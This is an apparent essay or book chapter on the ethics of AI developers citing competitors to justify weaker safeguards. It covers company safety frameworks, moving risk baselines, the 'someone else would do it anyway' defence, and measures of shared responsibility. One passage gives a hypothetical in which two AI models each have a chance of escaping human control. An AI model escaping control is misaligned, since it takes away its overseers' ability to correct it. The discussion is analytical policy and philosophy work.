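Some companies also consider their competitors when deciding how strong their safeguards must be. Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they would require if they found them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that thirteen organisations had published such a framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a provision could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

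OpenAI's provision, added in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the provision. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework containing the provision was still the foundation of how the company managed the most serious risks.

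Meta's February 2025 framework, which tests for decisiveness, comes closest to the inefficacy argument. Under it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If all twenty laboratories in version B applied this test and correctly predicted that the others would publish, each would find its own result below the threshold, and 10,000 people would die.

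The provisions at Google DeepMind and Microsoft are less explicit. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed a line that made its adoption of some safeguards depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it could still lower the security around a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this because it makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

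Anthropic has changed its position most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could consider weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further by separating what the company plans to do whatever others do from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

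The new policy (July version, still listed as current on 2 December; Anthropic, 2026) requires the company to explain its decision when it relies on this reasoning. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report.

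The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep pace with its rivals. The company promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models but can't yet make a strong case that they are safe, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. But its policy may also influence companies less inclined to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes honesty about commitments a company wouldn't keep in practice, but expresses concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

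### When weaker safeguards add no risk

Companies justify these provisions by saying that strict safeguards achieve little once a similar model is available without them. Williams and colleagues find this intuitive, but point out that it holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. If any of these conditions fails, a second company that weakens its safeguards gives attackers something new. Version B is designed to fail the last condition, since the attackers combine fifteen results.

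Other kinds of harm grow with the number of unsafe models or the number of people who use them. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second company that stops preventing such advice exposes its own customers to it too. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent.

A company would also have to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well the competitor's safeguards work. Companies find this hard to judge even for their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model required them. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and a company under pressure to release has a motive to underestimate its competitors' safeguards.

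Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. Transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they use the comparison to set a minimum level of safety. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. AI companies could adopt a similar rule and match the safest comparable model instead of the least safe.

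Courts don't always accept the defence either. Williams and colleagues give the analogy of a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could say that he would have fallen ill without that mine, but in some jurisdictions a court would hold all five operators liable for failing to protect him. The case has the same structure as version B with twenty publications.

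### Baselines that move

Even if each developer accurately compares its release with what is already available, the total risk can grow, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. If a rule forbade any release that adds more than one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, ten developers could each release a model that adds 0.5 points, and together they would raise the risk by five points without breaking the rule.

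| Release | Measured against the latest models | Measured against the world before any of them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 points, allowed | 0.5 points, allowed |
| Second | 0.5 points, allowed | 1 point, allowed |
| Third | 0.5 points, allowed | 1.5 points, forbidden |
| Tenth | 0.5 points, allowed | 5 points, forbidden |

All ten releases pass under the moving baseline and together add five points, whereas under the fixed baseline the third developer has to stop. The same accumulation defeats a risk threshold for single acts, but here it can happen even if every company measures its own contribution correctly and obeys the rule.

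A fixed baseline can lead to the opposite mistake, overstating what the models add. Suppose the ten models are interchangeable, so that the first raises the risk by five points and the others add nothing. Compared with the world before any of them, each model appears to add five points, for a total of fifty, when the real total is five. The fixed baseline correctly shows how much danger people face now, but not how much safer they would be if the tenth developer held back.

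According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)*, developers use various baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. A claim that a model adds little risk is therefore uninformative unless the developer specifies the baseline. The same company may use different baselines at different stages. For example, Anthropic's current policy partly defines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023, but the company can consider its competitors' current models when deciding whether to proceed.

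The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were the six companies above, objects that a fixed standard could handicap developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a standard from 2023 would become less realistic every year. But it admits that moving baselines allow "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up, and that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everyone.

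The reply identifies a real drawback of the rule. In the example, the third developer has to stop even though its model adds no more risk than the first developer's. If the two earlier developers were also the most reckless, the rule rewards them for hurrying. But this is a reason to divide the one point more fairly, not to allow five. Letting every developer use the same allowance does not help the people at risk unless the careful developers would protect them by staying in business. Whether they would depends on what would happen if they withdrew.

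### If one laboratory doesn't, another will

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover examined both the replacement defence and the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. His best-known example concerns the second claim. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager notices the loss of any single bean, but the villagers all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should count a harm too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable one.

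This doesn't answer the replacement defence. Suppose that whenever a bandit stays at home, his cousin takes his place and eats the same hundred beans. The villagers lose just as many beans, however we count them. Glover pointed out side effects that people who use the defence may overlook. Refusing can encourage others to refuse, and taking part can make it easier for others to join in. He also discussed a stricter rule, taken from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person may have to let a lie enter the world but must not be the one who brings it in. Under this rule, George should refuse the weapons job even if he is certain that another scientist will accept it.

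For someone who judges acts by expected harm, it matters how likely a replacement is and how much harm it would cause. If publishing would cause h expected deaths, and another group would otherwise, with probability q, publish a result causing h′ expected deaths, then publishing adds h − qh′ expected deaths. The table applies this to laboratory seven in version A, where its result adds 250 expected deaths, with the added assumption that an outsider may be able to supply the same result.

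| What happens if laboratory seven holds back | Expected deaths it adds by publishing |
|---|---|
| Nobody else publishes the result | 250 |
| Another group has a 90 percent chance of publishing it | 25 |
| Another group is certain to publish it | 0 |
| Another group is certain to publish a version that adds 400 expected deaths | −150 |

If the replacement would be equally harmful, the defence fully succeeds only when the replacement is certain. If it is 90 percent likely, publishing still adds 25 expected deaths, far too many to accept for a promotion. A more harmful replacement can make up for some doubt about whether it will come. If the chance of a replacement is even, the other group's version must be at least twice as harmful for publishing to add no expected deaths.

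A replacement may also come later. Suppose another group is certain to publish the same result in a year, any misuse would soon follow publication, and there is a 20 percent chance that defenders will have made the result harmless by then. Holding back reduces expected deaths from 250 to 200, even though the replacement is certain. People often say that someone else would do it anyway when they mean eventually. That may excuse George if the weapons programme hires another chemist a week after he refuses, but it is a poor excuse for a laboratory whose rivals are a year behind.

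A laboratory can also create the competition it uses as an excuse. If it shows that a method works, rivals may decide to invest in the same approach. It would then be wrong to cite those rivals as evidence that the method would have appeared just as soon without the laboratory. The laboratory should instead consider what they would have done if it had never published.

### When everyone gives the same excuse

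Suppose two laboratories have discovered the same dangerous result, and each is willing to publish only because it believes the other would publish anyway. One publishes first and says, truthfully, that holding back would have made no difference. The other could have said the same if it had published first. But this defence is true for each laboratory only because the other accepts it too. If each had expected the other to hold back, neither would have published.

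George's rival, however, may want the job for the salary and not care what George does. George can't then prevent the research by rejecting the excuse, because his rival isn't relying on it. So it matters why the replacement would act. If the reason is a belief that someone else will do it anyway, a conversation or a joint promise might stop both parties. If the reason is money or ambition, stopping them will probably take an enforceable rule.

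The defence that someone else would publish anyway can also be true in a field where nearly everyone is conscientious. Suppose nineteen other laboratories could each publish laboratory seven's result, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all nineteen refuse is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 86 percent. A laboratory can therefore be right to expect that another would publish without thinking badly of its colleagues.

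Some acts are wrong even if someone else would certainly have done them instead. A hired killer is still to blame when his client has a second killer waiting in the next room. Most people would say that he violated the victim's right to life, even though the second killer was willing to do the same. If Smith is right that people have a right against certain risks, a laboratory can infringe that right even though a rival was about to do so. The NESS test gives a similar result about causation. If attackers need laboratory seven's result and use it, its publication is a cause of the deaths, and a rival that would otherwise have published the same result is not.

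The defence therefore works best within the expected-harm account, where it becomes a calculation about what would happen otherwise. On the other accounts, it may reduce a laboratory's responsibility, but it doesn't show that the laboratory did nothing wrong.

### A careful developer in place of a careless one

In the AI industry, supporters of this defence often go further and say that if a careful company withdrew, a careless one would take its place and build something more dangerous. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where laboratory seven saves 150 lives in expectation by publishing. The argument is also relevant to whether a worried employee should join a company, but here it concerns what the company itself may do.

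Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of building AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being a fixed probability of disaster. Where many groups can build powerful systems, how they build them matters a great deal, including which safeguards they use and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If that is right, replacing a careless developer with a careful one could make everyone safer.

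But a careful company may join a careless one rather than replace it. Suppose a careless developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 2 percent chance. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk falls to 2 percent. If both continue and the risks are independent, it rises to 6.9 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the careful company would have to reduce its rival's risk to about 3.1 percent, for instance by sharing safety research or persuading a government to regulate them both. If the careful company's success makes its rival hurry, the total could exceed 6.9 percent.

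Even if the careful company does lower the total risk, some critics object that this doesn't permit it to do something wrong. Imagine that a terrorist is about to leave a bomb in a station, where it will kill fifty people. You could frighten him away by planting a smaller bomb there first, which would kill twenty. Most people would think you mustn't do this, even though thirty fewer people would die. On this view, if it is wrong to build a system with a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, it is still wrong even if another company would have built a worse one.

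The comparison is less damaging if the twenty people would have been among the fifty anyway. Your bomb then leaves none of them worse off, and thirty others live. The careful developer is in a similar position, because the same 8 billion people are at risk either way. If their risk falls from 5 to 2 percent, an ex ante contractualist would struggle to say what any of them could object to. Defenders of the company might compare it to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise probably die.

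But a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and the company doesn't have everyone's. People could also complain that they are subject to decisions they can't control, even if another company would have put them in greater danger. Someone may accept that the careful company is the better of the two and still want neither to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. The argument for the careful company is a better reason to choose one developer over another than to believe that somebody has to build the system.

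The defence also requires the company to show that no safer option was open to it. If it could have helped arrange a joint delay, or supported a law that stopped both developers, the comparison between 2 and 5 percent leaves out an option with a risk close to zero. A company that relies on the defence therefore has a stronger duty than others to work for such an agreement. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it promises to report its efforts to encourage regulation whenever it uses a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead in a high-risk industry.

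### Experiments on the replacement excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when their own choice seems to matter less. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered participants money to agree to the killing of mice. In the baseline condition, each participant decided alone about one mouse. In the main condition, groups of eight decided simultaneously about eight mice, and all eight mice died if at least one person chose the money. A significantly larger share of participants chose the money in groups than alone.

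A member of the group was decisive only if all seven others refused the money. If each had an even chance of refusing, the probability of this was 1 in 128. Choosing the money then killed an expected one-sixteenth of a mouse, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. By the expected-harm account, participants who thought this way had made no mistake, although they may have helped to kill eight mice. Falk, Neuber and Szech found that beliefs about being decisive were a main cause of the result.

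The group rule would have killed more mice even if nobody had changed their behaviour. If half of the people deciding alone refuse the money, half the mice survive. If eight people with the same even chance of refusing decide as a group, the mice survive only when all eight refuse, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening. People's extra willingness to take the money in a group makes the outcome only slightly worse. An industry in which any one company can release a dangerous capability works in much the same way, so appeals to each company's conscience may achieve little unless nearly every company responds.

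Falk, Neuber and Szech found the same pattern in a second experiment, where the choice concerned a charity instead of mice. The effect grew when participants repeated the experiment, perhaps because they learned that somebody in the group usually takes the money and became more willing to take it too. This growth suggests that the effect isn't simply due to people misunderstanding the rule at first and then correcting themselves.

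Bartling and Özdemir studied the excuse that someone else would do it anyway more directly in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They compared people's choices when another participant could take a selfish action they declined with their choices when no one else could. The possibility of being replaced made people more inclined to act selfishly when no social norm classed the action as immoral, but not when such a norm existed.

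These experiments show how people use the excuse, not whether it is a good one, and company boards may behave differently from laboratory participants. But the results suggest that the excuse will be most tempting where people haven't agreed that an action is wrong. They haven't agreed about much dual-use AI research, since many researchers regard openness as a virtue and disagree about which results are too dangerous to publish.

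A norm against publishing could also make the excuse that someone else would publish anyway less accurate. If nineteen other laboratories could publish the result and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one publishes is 86 percent. If the norm raised each laboratory's chance of refusing to 99 percent, that chance would fall to 17 percent. Laboratory seven's restraint would then prevent publication in most cases, and its director could no longer say that holding back was pointless.

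## Dividing responsibility between contributors and those who misuse their work

Even a strong norm against publishing will sometimes fail. Suppose all twenty laboratories publish in version B, and attackers combine the results and kill 10,000 people. The attackers are clearly responsible, because they meant to kill and could have stopped at any point. People disagree about whether the laboratories are also responsible, and to what degree.

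The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because someone else is also responsible. Two assassins who shoot the same victim at once are each as responsible for the death as a lone killer would have been. The attackers can therefore be fully responsible without being the only ones responsible, so their guilt alone doesn't excuse the laboratories.

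### When someone else chooses to do the harm

The usual argument is that a free and informed wrongdoer breaks the chain of responsibility. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré worked out this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die out when someone else deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the second person, not the first, caused the forest fire. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reasoned similarly in 2007 about a man who prepared a syringe of heroin for an acquaintance, who injected himself and died. The court quashed the man's manslaughter conviction because the acquaintance was a competent adult who had chosen to inject himself.

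This argument is partly right, because it treats the attackers as responsible adults who decided to kill. But it also implies, implausibly, that a laboratory that emailed its result to a known terrorist group didn't cause the deaths that followed. The criminal law could still punish that laboratory as an accomplice, so even on Hart and Honoré's view of causes, a person can be answerable for a crime that someone else committed.

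People sometimes have a duty to guard against wrongdoers. In a 1948 English case, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole some jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, although the thief had acted freely. We therefore can't say whether the attackers break the chain of causation until we know whether the laboratories had a duty to guard against them, which is the point in dispute.

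Uniacke (2013), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use*, proposes that you are answerable for what another person does if you could reasonably foresee it and your act gave that person the means or the opportunity. One of her examples is a bartender who serves drinks with due care but knows that some customer will eventually drive home drunk and may kill someone. She contrasts this with a person who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, knowing that they will torture a hostage in response. Unlike serving the drinks, the refusal doesn't give anyone the means to do harm.

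AI developers can foresee many uses of their models. Armies have uses for civilian software that plans routes or recognises images, so a company should expect that its model might be used in war. But AI strengthens many other technologies, so its uses are harder to list completely than those of a single chemical. One could conclude that developers are responsible for every use they could reasonably have foreseen, whatever they intended. On this view, they could reduce their responsibility by asking people with different kinds of expertise to test a model, marking its weights so that investigators can trace copies, and monitoring its use in conflicts.

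How strict this standard is depends on how specifically we describe the misuse. Everyone can foresee that somebody will misuse some AI model for something, so a description that broad would make every developer responsible for every crime that involves an AI model. Hardly anyone can foresee the particular town and date of an attack, so requiring that much detail would excuse almost every developer. It seems reasonable to choose a description between these two and hold laboratory seven responsible if it could foresee this kind of attack clearly enough to have a reason to publish differently.

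The condition about means causes more trouble in version B. In another chapter of the same book, Miller defends a "no means to harm" principle, which forbids foreseeably giving people the means to do great harm if they will do it when they get the chance. He allows exceptions, such as arming the police. But the attackers need fifteen results, so laboratory seven's result alone isn't a means to do great harm. On a literal reading, none of the twenty laboratories violates the principle, because none supplied fifteen. We could extend the principle to cover supplying part of the means when others will foreseeably supply the rest, but then we would again have to ask how much one contribution matters.

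### Whether good intentions excuse the publisher

None of the laboratories wanted anyone to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under this doctrine, you may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though you may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. The encyclopedia entry *Double Effect and Dual Use* draws a parallel between such cases and dual-use research, which also has good and bad results.

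Uniacke lists the four traditional conditions of double effect: the act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be large enough to compensate for the bad. Her example is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. He may swerve away from a group of children even though he will hit a pedestrian, because the pedestrian's presence does nothing to help him save the children, but he may not swerve into a pedestrian to avoid hitting a dog.

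Uniacke thinks dual-use research is not a typical case of double effect. In a typical case, a driver can see that he will almost certainly hit a pedestrian, and he will do it himself. A scientist usually can't tell how likely a misuse is, and it will happen only if someone else chooses to do it. Uniacke also argues that a person who meets the four conditions of double effect acts permissibly but, contrary to a common misunderstanding, remains responsible for the bad effect, meaning they must take it seriously beforehand, avoid it if possible and account for it afterwards. She adds that our duty to prevent a harm we have made possible is stronger than our general duty to prevent harm.

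So a director can't end the discussion by saying that the laboratory meant well. If its result helps doctors, publication easily meets the first three conditions and is permissible only if the benefit is large enough. In version B, with nineteen others certain to publish, whether it is large enough depends on whether we count all or none of the 10,000 deaths as effects of laboratory seven's publication. The doctrine provides no way to choose, so we still need an account of what each laboratory contributed.

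### Who has to look for the danger

If laboratories are responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, someone has to try to foresee it. In *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, Lev and Keren (2025) would divide the task of dealing with the risks between scientists and assessors who can reach a more complete and less biased judgement. They reject the view that scientists should ignore misuse and spend their time producing knowledge, because the benefits of knowledge don't always outweigh the danger. They also reject the view that scientists alone are responsible for dealing with the risks because they understand their own work best. Lev and Keren think that telling scientists to be cautious gives them too little guidance, and that scientists who weigh risks against benefits are prone to bias and may lack relevant knowledge.

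The bioethicist Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, also divides responsibility widely. Researchers decide what to study and share, funders decide what to reward, and governments regulate particular uses, but nobody can oversee everything that later happens to a result. He insists that dividing responsibility this way does not diminish it.

These proposals divide up the work before publication, but they don't settle who is to blame afterwards. Suppose an outside assessor wrongly clears laboratory seven's result. If the laboratory disclosed everything it knew and the assessor was careless, most of the blame belongs to the assessor. If the laboratory hid an awkward test, the assessor's approval doesn't excuse it. Dividing the task can also leave part of it undone. The laboratory may rely on the assessor to think of possible misuses, while the assessor considers only those the laboratory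 has described.

### Measuring each laboratory's responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a numerical measure of a contributor's responsibility. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that person's act decisive. If the act wasn't a cause of the outcome, the degree is zero. For example, if a candidate wins an election 11–0, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides to make that voter's vote decisive. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of those votes is already decisive, so the degree is 1.

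When all twenty laboratories publish in version B, five others would have had to hold back to make laboratory seven decisive. So k is 5 and laboratory seven's degree of responsibility is 1/6. The denominator is the number of laboratories that would have had to hold back to prevent the misuse, which we used earlier to measure how secure the misuse was. By this measure of responsibility, the more secure the misuse is, the less responsible each laboratory is for it.

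| Laboratories that publish | Degree of responsibility of each | Sum of the degrees | Equal share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 1/15 |
| 16 | 1/2 | 8 | 1/16 |
| 18 | 1/4 | 4.5 | 1/18 |
| 20 | 1/6 | 3.3 | 1/20 |

The degrees of responsibility always add up to more than one. If Zimmerman is right, this isn't a fault, because they have no fixed total to match. When exactly fifteen laboratories publish, any one of them could have saved all 10,000 people by not publishing, and an equal share of 1/15 badly understates that. But compensation does have a fixed total, which is $100 billion at the earlier price of $10 million per death. Charging each of the twenty laboratories a sixth of that would raise about $333 billion, while equal shares of $5 billion each would raise the right amount. So equal shares may suit compensation, where payments have to match the loss, without measuring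 how responsible anyone is.

A more serious worry is that the degrees fall as more people join in. Fifteen laboratories could each cut their responsibility from 1 to 1/6 by persuading five more to publish, though their own conduct would be no better. Zimmerman would object to this too. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives two assassins a degree of 1/2 each if either bullet is enough to kill, but a degree of 1 each if the victim is so tough that it takes both. One could also rank these cases the other way round, because an assassin whose bullet was enough on its own seems to have contributed everything the killing required, and one whose bullet needed help only part of it. The formula measures how close the outcome came to depending on a person, rather than how much that person contributed to it.

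It can also give odd results when contributors differ in size. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern discusses an 11–0 vote in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. The larger voter has a degree of 1. The smaller has a degree of 1/2, because it would be decisive after one change, if the larger voter split its eight votes equally. Suppose that a single company owns twelve of the twenty results and publishes them all. Laboratory seven would have been decisive if the company had published only seven of them, so its degree is also 1/2. If twelve separate laboratories owned those results instead, laboratory seven's degree would be 1/6. It is hard to believe that a laboratory becomes three times as responsible because other laboratories have merged. Halpern warns that the degree "does not act like probability at all".

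Contributors and murderers can also have the same degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition. The attackers have a degree of 1 because there would have been no attack without them. Each laboratory also has a degree of 1 when exactly fifteen publish. Chockler and Halpern don't present this as a moral verdict, since their definition deliberately leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had.

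They do take account of what people knew, by defining a separate degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility an agent could expect before acting. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which, the marksman who has it bears a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others bear none, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. In version A, if laboratory seven is sure that the other nineteen will publish, its degree of responsibility will be 1 if T is 20, 1/2 if T is 19, and so on down to 1/20 if T is 1, and zero if T is above 20. Averaged over all forty values of T, this gives a degree of blame of about 9 percent, compared with a 2.5 percent chance of being decisive. The degree of blame doesn't depend on luck, since it is the same whether T turns out to be 12 or 35.

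### When nobody counts as responsible

Stricter definitions of responsibility can leave nobody responsible for a harm that people could have prevented together. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study a definition under which agents are responsible only if they could have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did. In their example, two factories stand beside a river where 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish. If each factory dumps 10 kilograms, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. If each dumps 20 kilograms at the same time, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the fish alone.

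The gap is even wider in version B. If the laboratories decide at the same time, no laboratory can guarantee that fewer than fifteen others will publish, so none of them is responsible on this definition. This is true even when exactly fifteen publish and each could in fact have saved everyone.

Jiang and Naumov narrow the gap by having agents act in turn and asking who could have prevented the gap itself. Suppose the first factory dumps its 20 kilograms before the second decides. If it had held back, the second alone would have decided whether the fish died, and somebody would have been responsible for any deaths. The first factory is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They prove that when n agents act in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than n. In the laboratory case, one laboratory's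 decision can guarantee safety only after five others have held back. If all twenty publish in turn, nobody is responsible until the sixth order, which seems far too remote to justify blaming anyone for 10,000 deaths.

Another approach, similar to Parfit's, is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. In version B, each of the six laboratories in such a group can blame the other five. Jiang and Naumov warn of such a "circle of blame" and prefer to hold individuals accountable.

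It may be better to change who makes the decisions. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) looks for arrangements in which at least k agents are responsible for any harm that occurs. It shows that if redistributing control can achieve this, it can do so with only k agents. For example, a board with control over six of the twenty laboratories could always keep the total at fourteen or below, so it would be responsible if the misuse happened. Giving a second board control over six others would ensure that two bodies were responsible. This is a reason to set up such boards, though a board that didn't know T might be responsible in this sense without deserving blame.

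The gap results largely from the strict definition, since Braham and van Hees's account makes all twenty laboratories responsible if the attackers use all their results. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) defends a similar account, on which a person is responsible only if they caused the outcome and believed they could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. On this account, people avoid responsibility by making the outcome as unlikely as they can and, where possible, also making themselves unlikely to cause it.

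This order of priorities matters when a laboratory in version A publishes to forestall a rival that is certain to release something more dangerous. Braham and van Hees ask whether the laboratory minimised its own chance of causing the deaths, which it didn't. Beckers first asks whether it minimised the chance that the deaths would occur, which it did if it had no safer option. Beckers's order seems better for choosing between publishing and leaving the rival to go ahead, because the people at risk care more about whether they die than about whose result kills them.

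Deliberate misuse never leaves a complete gap in responsibility, because the attackers could always have ensured that there was no attack. In practice, however, there may be nobody left to blame if the attackers are dead or unknown and every laboratory relied on competent advice that turned out to be wrong. The victims' families would still need help, which a common fund could provide without anyone being found at fault.

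### Two laboratories and one unlucky result

Suppose laboratories seven and eight ignore the same warnings and publish equally dangerous results on the same day. The attackers choose fifteen of the twenty results at random, and they use laboratory seven's but never read laboratory eight's. The two laboratories differ only in luck, which philosophers call moral luck when it affects how we judge people. In the standard example, two drivers run a red light. One hits and kills a child who happens to be crossing, and the other gets a ticket.

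Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023) hold in *You Just Didn't Care Enough* that people are blameworthy for a harm only if their failure to care enough caused it. In one of their cases, Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window with a stone, and Billy, who would have thrown one if she hadn't, walks away. Billy cared as little as Suzy did, but no process connects his attitude to the broken window, so only Suzy is blameworthy for it. By the same reasoning, laboratory seven is blameworthy for the 10,000 deaths, and laboratory eight only for publishing recklessly.

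The lack of care must also concern the harm that occurred. Suppose Suzy wanted only to upset the couple and cared properly about their lives. If the shock of the broken window kills the husband, she isn't blameworthy for his death. Similarly, a laboratory that worked hard to rule out lethal attacks but dismissed the risk of fraud would be blameworthy if criminals used its result for fraud, but not if they found an unexpected way to kill with it.

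This doesn't mean that laboratory seven deserves more blame than laboratory eight. Gunnemyr and Touborg take no position on moral luck, but they mention Zimmerman's view that luck can affect what people are blameworthy for but not how blameworthy they are. On that view, both laboratories are equally blameworthy, although only one is blameworthy for the deaths. This seems the best way to reconcile the two judgements, since we learn nothing about how either laboratory behaved from the random choice among the twenty results.

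People don't always judge this way. In experiments that Raphael Max and Matthias Uhl published in 2023, participants thought the same investment less moral when it lost money, and were more likely to call it gambling. The philosopher Susan Wolf accepts part of this reaction. She thinks outsiders should blame the two drivers equally, but that the one who killed the child should accept a special connection with the death and feel worse about it. Laboratory seven could similarly be the first to apologise to the families, even if regulators should fine both laboratories the same amount.

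Gunnemyr and Touborg also have a reply to directors who blame one another. In a version of The Lake with three boat owners, Ann says that her lack of care didn't matter because Beth and Claire didn't care either. Her defence takes their attitudes as fixed and only her own as open to judgment, while Beth's defence takes Ann's and Claire's attitudes as fixed. Gunnemyr and Touborg argue that these defences are incompatible, and that because blame has a social function, we should be able to judge everyone from one perspective that they can all accept. From that perspective, all three could have cared enough, and all three are blameworthy for the ruined lake. This is a stronger answer to the twenty directors than insisting that someone must be at fault.

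Gunnemyr and Touborg's account of blame works less well once we include the attackers, who also caused trouble for their account of reasons. If the deaths would have been prevented had one attacker changed their mind, then laboratory seven's carelessness didn't make the deaths more secure, and the laboratory isn't blameworthy for them after all. The problem is worse for blame because the attackers are harder to leave out. The rule for blame covers anyone involved who cared too little, and Gunnemyr and Touborg advise including people in doubtful cases.

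### How courts have handled shared causes

If the families sued after twenty publications in version B, no laboratory would be liable under the usual "but for" test. Judges have sometimes relaxed that test when a harm had several sources.

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), Mr Wardlaw had developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust at work for eight years. Most of the dust came from a pneumatic hammer, and the employer had no way to prevent it at the time. The rest came from grinders, and an extraction fan would have removed it. The House of Lords made the employer pay because the grinder dust had made a material (more than trivial) contribution to the disease. The causal accounts rely on the same principle, that contributing to a harm can be enough for responsibility even if one's act didn't decide it. If the attackers drew on all twenty results, each laboratory made such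 a contribution, but if they used only fifteen, the families would have to prove which ones.

Asbestos cases raised that problem of proof. Doctors often can't tell which employer's asbestos caused a worker's mesothelioma, a type of cancer. In *Fairchild*, several employers had wrongfully exposed the same workers. The Court of Appeal rejected the claims because the claimants were "quite unable to prove who was the culprit", according to CMS's *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development in the law*. The House of Lords reversed this decision in 2002 and allowed workers to sue any employer that had materially increased their risk. According to Law Gazette's *Personal injury law*, one judge thought it "morally wrong" to exclude liability in such cases, but denied that raising the risk of an injury is the same as contributing to it. The House of Lords' decision is based on fairness,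 since it is better for a careless employer to pay for a cancer it may not have caused than for the worker to get nothing.

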